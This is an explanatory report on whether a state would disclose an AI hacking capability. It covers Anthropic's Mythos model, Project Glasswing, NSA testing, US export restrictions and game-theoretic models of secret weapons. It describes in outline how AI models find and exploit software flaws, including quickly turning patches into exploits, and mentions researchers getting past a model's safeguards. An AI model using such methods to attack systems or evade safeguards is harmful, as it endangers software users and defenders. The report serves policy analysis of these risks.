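# Would a State Disclose an Advanced AI Hacking Capability, and How Can Outsiders Estimate One?

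## What is an AI offensive cyber capability, and who has disclosed one?

An AI offensive cyber capability is the ability of an AI system, with the people and computers that run it, to find and exploit flaws in other parties' computer systems. Intelligence services have long employed human hackers for this work. In April 2026 the American AI company Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos Preview could do much of it unaided, and better than nearly all human specialists. The announcement raised the questions of whether a state with a comparable capability would disclose it and, if not, how anyone else could tell. A *hidden capability* is one that a state, or a developer under its authority, has but has not made public.

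### Flaws, exploits and patches

Suppose a hospital lets patients read their test results on a website, and each result has a number in the page's address. The site should check that the person asking for result 5012 is the patient it belongs to, but a programmer forgot to write that check. The omission is a *vulnerability*, a flaw in software or hardware that lets someone do what the system should forbid. It is a *zero-day* as long as nobody who could fix it knows about it. A small program that runs through all the numbers and saves every patient's results is an *exploit*, a working method of using the vulnerability. The corrected software is a *patch*. If two hundred hospitals run the same software, the patch protects only those that install it, and publishing it shows attackers the flaw that the others still have.

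Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, treats finding a software flaw and exploiting it as separate capabilities and notes that an attacker needs both. Exploited flaws were behind some of the most damaging attacks of the past decade, including WannaCry and NotPetya, according to *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* by the think tank IAPS. IAPS says an AI model first found a previously unknown vulnerability in 2024. Reported finds stayed in single or double digits for most of 2025. Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, then found more than 500.

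Who holds the model also matters. Anyone can download the learned parameters of an *open-weight model*, then run and modify it, and the developer cannot take it back or see what people do with it. Mythos is not open-weight. Its users send requests to computers that Anthropic or its cloud partners control, so Anthropic can refuse a request or cut off a user.

### Tests, uses and attacks

"Mythos can hack" might mean that the model did well in a test, that an organisation can use it to hack, or that somebody has used it to attack a real target. People often switch between these claims, but the evidence for each is different.

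The best independent test evidence comes from *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, by the AI Security Institute, a British government body. The institute built a *cyber range*, a simulated computer network for testing attacks, with 32 steps from first reconnaissance to full control. It estimated that a human would need 20 hours to complete them. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, succeeding in three of ten attempts. But the network had no active defenders, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. The institute concluded that Mythos could attack small, weakly defended networks once someone had given it access, but would not say the same of well-defended ones.

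What an organisation can do with the model depends on its staff, money and purpose. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic's team put a program and its source code on an isolated computer, asked the model to look for a vulnerability, ran many copies in parallel, and used a further run to filter out trivial results. Human specialists then checked the most serious findings before anyone contacted the software's makers. A thousand runs on OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security, cost under $20,000 and found a 27-year-old flaw. The paper also reports that Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked for an exploit in the evening and had a working one by morning. The model therefore replaces some expertise, but it does not supply access to a foreign ministry's network or analysts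 who know what to look for there. An intelligence service already has people for that, which is why the definition of AI offensive capability includes the people as well as the model.

The public record contains almost nothing about Mythos being used to attack real targets. The Financial Times reported in June 2026 that about six Anthropic engineers were working inside the National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals-intelligence service, to help it use Mythos for offensive operations. Two people familiar with the arrangement said the model would be useful for getting into networks in countries like China or Iran (Paganini, 2026, *Anthropic Deploys Engineers to Support NSA Use of Mythos*). It remained unclear whether the engineers took part in live operations or only helped set the model up.

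### The Mythos disclosure

The first disclosure was an accident. On 26 March 2026, Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic had left a draft blog post in a publicly searchable data store. The draft named the model and warned of unprecedented cybersecurity risks. Anthropic then confirmed that it was testing a new model, which it called "a step change", with selected customers.

Anthropic made its planned announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), on 7 April. The company said it had used Mythos Preview over a few weeks to identify thousands of zero-days, including some in every major operating system and web browser. It named eleven partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, that would use the model to find and fix flaws in their own systems. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also received access, but Anthropic said it had no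 plan to make the model generally available. It had also been in "ongoing discussions" with US officials about the model's offensive and defensive abilities, it said, so at least one government knew a good deal before the public did.

Anthropic also withheld nearly all of the flaws. Carlini and colleagues explained that more than 99% had not yet been patched, so publishing them would have helped attackers. They acknowledged that this made some of their claims hard to verify, and as a partial remedy they published cryptographic hashes of some of the withheld documents. A hash is a short string computed from a text. Any change to the text changes the string, and nobody can recover the text from the string. When Anthropic releases a document, readers can use its hash to confirm that the company already had it in April. Until then, they can't tell from the hash whether the flaw is real or serious.

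By 22 May, Anthropic had reported in an update, also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026), that it and roughly 50 partners had found over 10,000 vulnerabilities of high or critical severity. Mozilla alone had fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser. In a separate scan of open-source software, reviewers (nearly all from outside security firms) had examined 1,752 findings that the model rated high or critical, and judged 1,587 of them real. Of 530 serious flaws that Anthropic had reported to open-source maintainers, only 75 had patches.

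The security writer Bruce Schneier found this suspicious. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, he called the project "a fantastic PR move" and objected that Anthropic was asking the public to trust it about data it would not release. Anthropic explains the low number of patches by saying that maintainers, many of them volunteers, cannot keep up, and that most of the customary 90 days before publication had not yet passed. That is plausible, and the British test and Mozilla's repairs give outsiders some evidence besides Anthropic's word. But Schneier's objection still applies to the large majority of the claimed flaws, which nobody outside the process could inspect.

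Anthropic then widened access quickly. On 2 June it added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). A week later it released Claude Fable 5 to the public, with safeguards meant to stop people from hacking with it (Axios, *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use*, 2026). Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, went only to trusted partners.

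#### What the NSA's trial found

The NSA was among the organisations with early access. According to eWeek's *NSA Tests Anthropic's Mythos Model on Microsoft Security Flaws*, officials told Bloomberg that the agency had tried the model on Microsoft software and liked its speed and efficiency. They did not say what flaws the tests had found.

Senator Mark Warner gave a much more dramatic account on 11 June at a Senate Banking Committee hearing, *AI and the American Dream* (2026), whose listed witnesses included nobody from the NSA. He said that Mythos "broke into almost all of our classified systems" in hours, and attributed the claim to General Joshua Rudd, who heads the agency. Straight Arrow's *No, the NSA wasn't hacked by AI. Here's what actually happened* explains that Warner was describing an internal exercise in which government testers attacked their own networks. Social media users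 turned his remark into a false claim that an AI had breached the NSA. Shashank Joshi, who had quoted Warner in The Economist, later wrote that it would be a mistake to take the words literally, since the result surely depended on other tools and very particular conditions.

An unnamed US official later gave a narrower version, reported in the Associated Press article *Anthropic's Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (2026). The official said that testers using Mythos had identified certain vulnerabilities in highly sensitive systems within hours, but that this did not mean the model could exploit them in that time. This version is safer to rely on because it describes flaws found in a test, whereas Warner described break-ins. Neither account is a published result, and the NSA declined to comment.

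#### The June restrictions

On the evening of 12 June the US government ordered Anthropic to bar all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic itself announced the order in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), and complained that the government's letter gave no specific details of the security concern. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it shut both models off for everyone. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the letter, Bloomberg reported in *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). The government did not publish the order, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026).

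The administration and Anthropic disagree about what led to the export controls. A senior administration official blamed Anthropic's "recklessness" in responding to problems with the release, FOX Business reported in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. Anthropic wrote in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that researchers at Amazon had found a way past some of Fable 5's safeguards, and that much weaker models could reproduce everything the researchers obtained.

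The restrictions also affected government users. On 24 June, DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* that parts of the agency had lost access to the model. Two days later the government restored access to Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations, and on 30 June it lifted the controls. *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (Axios, 2026) reports that in the same weeks OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small set of approved customers, at the government's request. By October, Anthropic was offering security professionals its strongest models, including Mythos 5.1, through three tiers of vetted access.

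As one outcome of the dispute, Anthropic committed to giving US agencies expanded early access to any model that materially advances the frontier in areas relevant to national security. So the US government will know about each such model's new capability for some time before the public does.

#### A company's reasons

Everything above began with a company's decision to publish. Anthropic's stated reason was to let defenders repair their software before other developers reached the same level, which it expected within 6 to 12 months. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) add in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* that the model's skill at building complete attacks was a primary reason for limiting its release. Publicity also helps Anthropic sell its products, and after the leak in March the company could no longer keep the model's existence secret.

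A government might have none of these motives. It has no customers to win, and an intelligence agency that plans to use a flaw wants it to stay unpatched. Anthropic's project, by contrast, could succeed only by telling software makers about the flaws in their products. The American government's conduct in these months fits that difference, since what the public learned about the NSA and Mythos came from a senator, unnamed officials and the press.

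### What "comparable" means

A *comparable capability* is one that matches a named reference model on stated tasks at a stated date. If the model, tasks and date aren't specified, two people can agree on all the facts and still disagree about whether a rival "has a Mythos".

The most confusion is about which task a claim covers. Schneier denies that Mythos is better than other models at finding vulnerabilities. Epoch AI, which gathered about fifteen sets of cyber tests, calls it a major advance in developing exploits. Both could be right, because these are different tasks. More than 100 security experts went further than Schneier in a letter quoted by the Associated Press, writing that Mythos models were "not uniquely good" at either one. However, they were arguing for an end to the June restrictions, which this point supported. Anthropic maintained that weaker models could match what the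 Amazon researchers got from Fable 5, and also that Mythos 5 surpassed every other model at finding and exploiting flaws. These two claims are consistent because the Amazon findings were easy ones.

A task used to describe a capability should specify how much computation the model may use. The AI Security Institute allowed Mythos Preview up to 100 million tokens (words or pieces of words that the model reads and writes) per attempt. It found that performance kept improving up to that limit and expected further gains beyond it. A state with more computers could therefore get better results from an equally good model.

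The model's name and the date matter because "Mythos" has meant Mythos Preview, Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1 within a single year. A rival that matched the April model in October had matched a six-month-old system. When the Chinese security firm 360 claimed to have a similar model, the researcher Eugenio Benincasa judged that it was approaching Mythos's reasoning abilities but did not yet equal them, The CyberWire reported. His judgment is useful only to readers who know which version of Mythos he meant.

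### Five levels of disclosure

"Disclosing a capability" can mean anything from a one-line boast to handing over the model.

| Level | What others learn | How far Anthropic went |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Existence | That there is such a capability | Confirmed it after the leak of 26 March |
| 2. Strength | How well it performs, and on what | Published test results and counts of flaws; gave the British institute access for its own tests |
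| 3. Method | How it works | Described its search procedure in outline; gave no recipe for building the model |
| 4. Flaws | Which vulnerabilities it found | Described fewer than 1% in April; published hashes for some of the rest |
| 5. The model | The system itself, to use or examine | Gave access to chosen organisations, then released a safeguarded version to the public; kept the parameters |

The levels do not have to come in order. A government could report a flaw to a software maker without mentioning that an AI found it, which discloses something at level 4 and nothing at level 1. Disclosure can also differ by audience. The NSA was using Mythos while the public had only descriptions and figures. *Selective disclosure* means revealing some facts about a capability, at a chosen time, while keeping others secret. Anthropic's announcement was an elaborate example.

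Most disclosures are permanent. After the US government cut off access to Mythos in June, people still knew that the model existed and how well it had scored. The government could suspend the model only because Anthropic had kept the parameters, and an open-weight release would have permanently removed that option.

Anyone trying to judge a rival usually needs to know how strong its capability is, but a bare claim of strength is easy to make. Anthropic supported its claim by letting an outside institute test the model and by naming flaws that others could confirm. A state that refuses to do either gives outsiders no evidence beyond the claim itself.

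## When does a state gain by revealing a secret weapon?

A state has to reveal a secret weapon to deter a rival or win concessions with it, but doing so gives its rivals a reason to work on a defence. Most weapons, such as tanks, still work after an enemy learns about them. *Invisible Doomsday Machines* (Green and Long, 2017) uses the term "clandestine capabilities" for those that may not. Its example is an alleged American effort to disable North Korean missiles before launch by cyber and electronic means. If North Korea learned which weaknesses the Americans were exploiting, it could fix them, and the capability might become worthless.

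If a state keeps a weapon secret, its rival plans as though the weapon did not exist. *Selective Disclosure* (Mahnken, 2020) quotes President Reagan's science adviser as saying, "There's no deterrence in a black program," where "black" means secret. If the state claims to have the weapon without showing it, the rival may not believe the claim. A demonstration is more convincing, but it may help the rival build a countermeasure.

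### Why rivals discount unproven claims

The political scientist James Fearon explained the disbelief as part of a larger puzzle about why states fight at all. Both sides lose something by fighting, so some settlement should always leave both better off. In an example from Fearon (1995), *Rationalist Explanations for War*, two states dispute $100, and a war would cost each of them $20. If each is certain of winning, each values war at $80, and no division of the $100 can satisfy both. If they agreed that the odds were even, each would value war at only $30, and many divisions would suit both better than fighting.

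Both states would therefore gain from comparing their strength honestly. But each wants the larger share, so each has a reason to exaggerate what it can do. A state may also have a reason to hide its strength, if revealing it would expose its forces or spoil a surprise attack.

In Fearon's model, one state decides how much to take, and a second state can first announce how hard it would fight. Suppose the announcement is cheap talk, meaning that making it carries no penalty. If the first state took less after hearing a tough announcement, the second state would make one whether it was strong or weak. The first state therefore learns nothing from the announcement and takes the same amount whatever it hears.

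To be informative, a signal has to involve a sacrifice or risk that a weaker or less determined state would not want to accept. Fearon's examples include mobilising troops, signing alliances and making public commitments that would embarrass leaders who backed down. These work best for showing a willingness to fight. With a secret weapon, the rival doubts whether the weapon exists and works, so the natural response is a demonstration that a state without it could not stage.

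States do stage demonstrations, however. Mahnken describes American missile-defence tests in 1983 and 1984 that were part of an effort to deceive the Soviet Union. The directors planned to blow up the target if the interceptor came close enough, but the first three interceptors missed by too much. For the fourth test, they removed the explosive and illuminated the target to help the interceptor's sensors find it. Officials then reported a success. A demonstration is therefore convincing only to the extent that the audience can check the test conditions.

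Fearon's historical example is Japan on the eve of its war with Russia in 1904. Russian leaders thought they would almost certainly win, while the Japanese chief of staff gave Japan a fifty-fifty chance if it attacked immediately. Japan had the better intelligence service, and it knew how much a decade of reform had improved its relatively untested army. Its government was willing to compromise, but it could not correct Russia's mistake, because the Russians had no reason to believe what Japan said about the quality of its forces, and explaining the plan for winning would have made it less likely to work. Russia refused to make real concessions, and Japan went to war.

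### Green and Long's two conditions

Japan had to choose just before a war, when secrecy is most valuable. Scholars who focused mainly on such moments concluded that states should rarely reveal this kind of advantage. In *Conceal or Reveal*, Green and Long (2019) accept the trade-off but argue that it can favor revealing during a long peacetime rivalry.

The case for revealing a secret weapon starts with political gains in peacetime. Holmes (2020) points out in *Article Review 145* that a rivalry has many audiences, including allies, undecided governments and voters at home, and that people tend to side with the likely winner. A state that looks strong can benefit from this for years. Revealing the weapon hurts it militarily only if a war comes while the secret would still have been useful.

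How much a state loses by revealing a capability depends on two conditions. The first is uniqueness, meaning whether the state has, or could develop, something else that does the same job. The second is the adversary's responsiveness, which may be low because a countermeasure is technically difficult or expensive, or because the adversary's armed forces resist adopting it. Green and Long expect a state to reveal a capability when the state can replace it and doubts that the adversary will respond effectively.

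Green and Long illustrate the extremes with two cases from the 1980s. According to East German intelligence sources, the United States developed an electronic-warfare programme called CANOPY WING to interfere with Soviet military command, including control of nuclear forces. The programme would have been very valuable in a war, and the Soviets could have fixed the weaknesses it exploited fairly easily if they had learned of it, so Green and Long regard concealment as the obvious choice. In 1983, by contrast, the Reagan administration released intercepted Soviet air-defence communications after a Soviet aircraft shot down a Korean airliner. The interception method was useful but hardly unique. Changing procedures and encryption would have been expensive for the Soviet Union, and its air-defence forces were likely to resist a major overhaul. Releasing the intercepts let the administration show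 that Moscow was lying about how the airliner came down.

#### The submarine evidence

Green and Long's main evidence is a long case study of American efforts to track Soviet submarines. They write in their abstract that it confirms the theory's predictions. In the 1960s the United States was very good at following the submarines that carried Soviet nuclear missiles. American leaders kept this secret because they feared the Soviets would respond, for instance by building quieter boats. A spy ring then gave the secret away. The Soviets did respond, and the United States needed years to recover some of its lost advantage.

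American officials later spoke more openly about the threat to these submarines. *U.S. Declaratory Policy on Soviet SSBN Security 1970 to 1985* (Perse, 1986) noted that officials often said the Soviet Union expected Western attacks on its missile submarines in a war, and that American statements may have encouraged this expectation. Early Soviet missiles had such short ranges that the submarines had to approach the American coast. Longer-range missiles had meanwhile allowed them to stay in "bastions", home waters where aircraft, land-based missiles and surface ships could protect them.

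The spy ring is the most persuasive part of this history because it shows what happened once the secret was out, but it may overstate the harm from deliberate disclosure, since spies can pass on technical details that a government would withhold. The move to the bastions is weaker evidence that the United States gained by talking openly. Holmes attributes the move to longer-range missiles, better Western submarine hunting and a long-standing Soviet preference for defence, which could have had the same effect without any American statement. Because the case covers only one rivalry, it is more useful for illustrating the two conditions than for estimating how much each one matters.

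### A decision rule with illustrative numbers

The two conditions can point in opposite directions, for example when a capability is irreplaceable but the adversary is slow. A state then has to compare amounts. Let *G* be the political gain if the rival believes the revelation, and *b* the chance that it does. Let *V* be the military value that the state loses if the rival counters the weapon, and *c* the chance that the revelation causes the rival to do so. The state gains by revealing when

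*G* × *b* > *V* × *c*

The numbers in this example are illustrative. Suppose the political gain is worth 60 points and the military value 100, and a full demonstration has a 90% chance of convincing the rival and a 70% chance of leading it to a countermeasure.

| Situation | Expected gain | Expected loss | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full demonstration | 60 × 0.9 = 54 | 100 × 0.7 = 70 | Conceal |
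| Bare claim, which few believe and which gives little away | 60 × 0.1 = 6 | 100 × 0.1 = 10 | Conceal |
| Demonstration that is certain to convince | 60 × 1.0 = 60 | 100 × 0.7 = 70 | Conceal |
| Full demonstration to a slow rival | 60 × 0.9 = 54 | 100 × 0.3 = 30 | Reveal |
| Full demonstration by a state that can replace half the lost value | 60 × 0.9 = 54 | 50 × 0.7 = 35 | Reveal |

Better proof alone cannot make disclosure worthwhile in this example, because even certain belief brings only 60 points against an expected loss of 70. Disclosure becomes worthwhile if the chance of a countermeasure drops below 54%, or if the state can replace enough of the capability to bring its potential loss below about 77 points. These thresholds put numbers on Green and Long's two conditions. A larger political gain would also make disclosure worthwhile, but *G* would have to rise to about 78.

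The chance *c* should include only the risk that the revelation adds, so a state loses less by revealing a secret that would probably not last anyway. Suppose the rival has a 40% chance of finding a countermeasure even if the state says nothing. If the demonstration raises that chance by only 30 percentage points, the expected loss is 30, and the state should reveal.

In practice *b* and *c* tend to rise together, because a demonstration detailed enough to convince the rival's engineers also shows them where to look for a defence. A state therefore can't simply choose the most convincing proof available.

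### Partial disclosure, copying and the costs of secrecy

A state can make a disclosure convincing with less risk of a countermeasure by showing what the weapon does while hiding how it does it. Green and Long believe the United States did this in the 1980s with stealth aircraft, by letting the Soviets learn that the technology worked while feeding them false information about it. If such a partial disclosure had an 80% chance of being convincing and a 40% chance of leading to a countermeasure, the expected gain in the example above would be 48 and the expected loss 40, so the state should make the partial disclosure.

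Holmes reaches a similar conclusion with a different argument. He objects that Green and Long use "capability" to mean a piece of hardware rather than the ability to do something. A navy can show that it is able to hit ships several hundred miles away without publishing the technical details of the missile and its sensors. Holmes is right that states have options besides revealing and concealing, though Green and Long's proposal for deception already allows for this.

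Revealing the weapon might also help a rival copy it. David Allison and Stephen Herzog raised this risk, known as technological diffusion, when they responded to the 2019 article in a published exchange with Green and Long, *Clandestine Capabilities and Technological Diffusion Risks* (2020). The simple rule has no term for it. In the partial-disclosure example, suppose that the state would lose 40 points if the rival had a copy, and that disclosure raises the chance of this by 30 percentage points. The expected loss then rises by 12 points to 52, so the state should conceal the weapon after all. The added risk is large if the rival had not known that such a weapon was possible, but small if the rival is already building one or if knowing that the weapon exists does little to help build it.

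Secrecy can also make a weapon less effective. Holmes warns that a force that cannot practise with a weapon under realistic conditions may use it badly. Mahnken's example is the *mitrailleuse*, an early machine gun that the French developed in the 1860s. They kept it so secret that they had little chance to work out how best to use it, and it made hardly any difference in the Franco-Prussian War. Green and Long describe a modern version of the problem, in which participants in classified war games must trust that certain secret capabilities exist and will work. One American wargamer called these "magic pixie dust". A weapon that its own commanders don't understand is less useful than its designers think, so the military value in the rule may be overstated.

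A government's silence doesn't necessarily mean that anyone weighed the options and chose it. Mahnken notes that classification rules and other routines often settle the matter by default. According to Green and Long, the few officials who can see most of a government's secret programmes are usually very senior and very busy.

### Why a strong state may feign weakness

Fearon wrote in 1995 that no one had worked out the theoretical logic of concealing strength. Slantchev's *Feigning Weakness* (2010) models it, with China's entry into the Korean War as the motivating case.

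In the autumn of 1950 the United States was deciding whether to push into the North and unite Korea by force. China apparently wanted to deter this and issued warnings, but American officials saw few of the preparations that a serious threat would have required. In late November the American command estimated that at most about 70,000 Chinese "volunteers" faced more than 440,000 UN troops. China had in fact moved over 300,000 soldiers into North Korea, with orders to hide by day and to stand motionless if an aircraft appeared. The UN offensive of 24 November collapsed under a mass counterattack. If China had shown those troops earlier, it might have deterred the advance.

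In Slantchev's model, one state knows whether it is strong or weak, and demands a share of something in dispute. Its opponent can accept or fight, and can pay to mobilise extra forces before fighting. Those forces are worth their cost only against a strong enemy, so the opponent will mobilise if it thinks the other side is likely enough to be strong.

This gives a strong state two conflicting aims. A large demand signals strength and may win a better settlement, but if the opponent refuses, the state faces an enemy that has prepared properly. A modest demand, like one a weak state would make, brings a worse settlement but keeps the advantage of surprise. Slantchev finds that a strong state will sometimes make the modest demand, because surprise in a possible war makes up for what it gives away in negotiations.

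A state that sends no costly signal is therefore not necessarily weak. But this result depends on a serious chance of war and on an opponent that could make good use of a warning, so states should have less reason to conceal their strength during a long peace. Historians also disagree about the Korean case. Some think China's threats were credible and Washington wrongly dismissed them. Others think China wanted to fight, in which case it had no reason to deter anyone and its secrecy needs no special explanation. Slantchev rejects both views.

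### Revealing a weapon to provoke a response

Mahnken, who heads an American defence think tank, argues that a rival's response can be the purpose of revealing a weapon, rather than a drawback. He distinguishes standard programmes, which a government announces from the start, from classified programmes, which it hides to delay the rival's response. He uses the term "selective disclosure" for revealing a capability in order to provoke a response, preferably an expensive and unproductive one.

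His Cold War examples include the Soviet MiG-25 interceptor and SA-5 missile. The Soviet Union developed both at great expense to counter fast, high-flying American aircraft, most of which never entered service. Neither was well suited to stopping the low-flying bombers the United States deployed. In such a case, *V* × *c* is no longer simply a loss. If the countermeasure costs the rival more than the weapon was worth to its owner, the owner should want the rival to build it.

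Mahnken proposes five criteria for deciding what to reveal:

- how important the rival thinks the capability is;
- how the rival's bureaucracy would react to the news;
- how quickly the rival could counter it;
- how much effort a countermeasure would take;
- how quickly and easily the revealing state could take its own next step.

The third and fifth come close to Green and Long's conditions. The fourth matters most when the aim is to provoke a response, because a capability that is cheap to counter imposes little cost on the rival and is better kept secret. Mahnken notes that states have protected codebreaking and electronic-warfare techniques especially closely because rivals can counter them quickly. He also sees value in revealing capabilities near the end of their useful life, which fits the earlier point about secrets that will not last.

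He doubts that the Cold War approach would transfer easily to China. The Soviet economy was a fraction of the size of the American one, so the United States could afford exchanges that cost it more than they cost Moscow. He thinks exchanges with China would have to favour the United States, perhaps heavily. His suggestion that a government might hint at capabilities that do not exist is more problematic, because each bluff that a rival discovers gives it another reason to disbelieve the next true claim. The Pentagon ended its missile-defence deception partly because it feared that discovery would damage belief in American technological superiority.

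### Revealing a weapon in a crisis

Mahnken thinks revelations work better in peacetime, because news of a weapon is unlikely to outweigh the political motives that drive a crisis. Jensen and colleagues (2024) are more optimistic about revelations during a crisis. In *Competition in the Shadow of Technology*, a study for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, they use a formal model of two rival states to identify three situations in which a state might rationally reveal a secret capability.

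In the first situation, "reveal to substitute", a state is much stronger than its rival realises and shows a new weapon instead of moving forces. This works only if the rival notices the weapon and revises its view of the military balance. In the second, "reveal to reduce risk", two rivals are similar in strength, and one is taking large risks because its leaders fear losing something. The other reveals a capability to make the danger clear and gain time for negotiation. In the third, "reveal to compensate", a state wants to correct the impression left by its poor performance in another war. For this reason, the study predicted that Russia, after its setbacks in Ukraine, would show off new weapons more than the United States would.

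Most of the study's examples are hypothetical confrontations over Taiwan and in the South China Sea, so they explain why a state might reveal a weapon but don't show that revealing one works. The second situation seems the least promising because it requires leaders who are already misjudging the risks to interpret new evidence correctly and quickly.

A crisis also changes both sides of the decision rule. The rival has less time to develop a countermeasure before the crisis ends, which lowers *c*. But it also knows that the other state has a strong reason to bluff, which lowers *b* for any claim without proof. Revealing a weapon in a crisis therefore makes most sense when the state can prove its claim at once and the rival would need months or years to counter the weapon. If the weapon depends on a flaw that the rival can repair in a few days, the rival may fix it before the crisis ends.

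## Does an AI that finds software flaws reward secrecy more than other weapons do?

A single software exploit seems to reward secrecy more than almost any other weapon does. It stops working against a system once the system's owner patches the flaw, and patching a flaw costs much less than building a quieter submarine. A warning gives defenders a reason to patch sooner. Much state hacking is also espionage, which works only while the target is unaware of it. These reasons roughly hold for a single exploit, but they are weaker for an AI model that keeps finding new flaws, because a state can reveal that it has such a model without naming any flaw.

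### How long exploits last

Exploits used to last for years. In 2017 the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, published a study of more than 200 zero-days from 2002 to 2016. Their average life expectancy was 6.9 years, and the median time to build a working exploit was 22 days, according to Federal Times' *New study on software vulnerabilities could be resource for policymakers* (2017). The data came from a private research group whose members were active in the grey and white markets for exploits, as Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* explains. The sample therefore contains only flaws that professionals had turned into exploits, and the results may not apply to ordinary bugs.

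Exploits can last that long only if other people rarely find the same flaws. *Bug Collisions Meet Government Vulnerability Disclosure* (Herr, Ablon and colleagues, 2017) uses "collision rate" for the share of flaws that more than one party finds independently. *SoK* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that others rediscover about 5.7% of privately held zero-days each year. At that rate, a state with 100 zero-days would lose about six in the first year and still have two-thirds after 6.9 years. Lawfare pointed out that if flaws live long enough and rediscovery is rare enough, officials acting in good faith would seldom vote to disclose a flaw from the NSA's stock.

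AI has made it more common for different people to find the same flaw independently. Willison (2026) quotes Willy Tarreau, a Linux developer, on the security list for the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. Reports rose from two or three a week to between five and ten a day, and duplicate reports from different people began to arrive daily, which had never happened before. In May, Tarreau told other kernel developers (*Documentation*, 2026) that a model on his own machine had found a recently published flaw without any hint. He concluded that if one person's AI can find a flaw, somebody else's probably will. *Security bugs*, in the Linux kernel documentation, requires anyone who used AI to find a bug to treat it as public, because bugs found this way surface with several researchers, "often on the same day".

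That is a sensible rule for maintainers, but it exaggerates how much different searches overlap. Only about one of the five to ten reports a day was a duplicate, so most flaws on the list still had a single finder. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured the overlap under controlled conditions in *Benchmarking Open-Ended Vulnerability Discovery in Windows Kernel Binaries*. They gave seven AI models twelve components of the December 2025 version of Windows, without source code or hints. The models found 70 distinct flaws that still crashed the September 2026 version, but only 16 of these were found by more than one model. Often a second model had read the same code and missed the flaw.

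*HoF-Bench* (2026) also found that the flaws different models miss overlap only partly, even when the models are given the vulnerable files. Of the eleven flaws that all ten models missed, nine were in C, the main language of operating-system kernels. Linux is also written in C, so the number of people searching it probably accounts for many of its duplicates.

In the Windows experiment, the models reported 64 flaws of the two most serious kinds, which could let an attacker run code or gain higher privileges. This total counts a flaw twice if two models found it. Nine months of Microsoft's updates stopped 54 of the 64 attacks from working. At the rate implied by RAND's average for zero-days, the updates would have stopped about seven. The comparison is rough, since AI models may mostly find flaws that other searchers also find. But a state that relies on AI for its exploits should expect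 many of them to last only months.

An exploit still works on systems that haven't installed the patch. In 2025, organisations had fully fixed only 26% of the flaws on the US government's list of those already under attack, down from 38% a year earlier, according to a Verizon study of more than 13,000 organisations reported by CyberScoop. The median time to patch a flaw fully rose from 32 to 43 days. These delays help criminals, who can attack whichever organisation is slow, more than they help an intelligence service that wants one particular ministry. Publishing a patch also quickly ends the holder's monopoly, because others can turn the patch into an exploit. Lbath and colleagues note that Mythos Preview has done this within hours for browser engines.

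### What a warning changes

A warning about a particular flaw lets the software's maker write a patch. A government that announced an AI capability would give only a general warning. The closest thing to a test of such a warning's effect is Anthropic's announcement of April 2026. Lbath and colleagues counted 89,749 newly disclosed vulnerabilities from January to October 2026, against 39,638 in the same months of 2025. Software makers' disclosures about their own products rose 2.8-fold. Where the age of the code was known, serious flaws at least ten years old came to light 6 to 11 times as often. Yet in a large sample of reports to vendors, the median time from report to fix stayed between 96 and 119 days, as it had every year since 2016.

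So defenders found far more flaws but did not repair each one faster. In May, Pesoli and Errico (2026) had argued in *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* that the scarce resource would be maintainers' capacity to review and release fixes. Anthropic's (2026) figures fit that argument. By 2 November, the company had reported 5,087 flaws to open-source projects and knew of patches for 629. A general warning threatens the holder of a secret exploit mainly because it may prompt somebody to search the code that the exploit targets. This risk is greatest for exploits of old, widely used code.

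The events of 2026 probably overstate what a government's announcement would do. Anthropic gave defenders the model as well as the news, and other capable models came out in the same months. Lbath and colleagues could not determine how much of the increase AI caused. By late 2026, another announcement would also tell defenders little new.

### What the target must not know

Espionage depends on the target not knowing about a particular intrusion. A foreign ministry that discovers an intruder will try to remove them, however they got in. But a government that is a likely target already assumes that rival services are trying to read its communications. If it learned that one of them had a better tool, it still wouldn't know which computer to examine.

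The danger grows as a state discloses more detail. If it revealed that its model was especially good against one make of router, the owners of those routers would inspect them. Blank, in *Anthropic Mythos*, expects a larger loss as companies scan their software with such models and patch flaws that intelligence agencies have used for years, causing the agencies' sources to "go dark". But that loss would come from defenders having good models, whether or not any government admitted to owning one.

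### A source of exploits and a stock of them

A state's stock is the exploits it already holds, and a source is whatever supplies new ones, such as a team of hackers, a broker or an AI model. A state shrinks its stock when it reveals an exploit, but it gives up no exploit directly when it reveals only that it has a source.

The number of usable exploits a state holds settles at about *r* × *L*, where *r* is the number of new exploits a month and *L* is how many months each lasts on average. In the table below, 83 months is RAND's average of 6.9 years. The Windows experiment implies five months for serious flaws if they disappear at a steady rate. The other numbers are illustrative.

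| Situation | New exploits a month | Average life in months | Usable exploits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human team before AI | 1 | 83 | 83 |
| Same team once others search with AI | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| State with a strong AI model, undisclosed | 10 | 5 | 50 |
| Same state after disclosure makes rivals more careful | 10 | 4 | 40 |
| Same state once rivals scan their own software with an equally good model | 2 | 4 | 8 |

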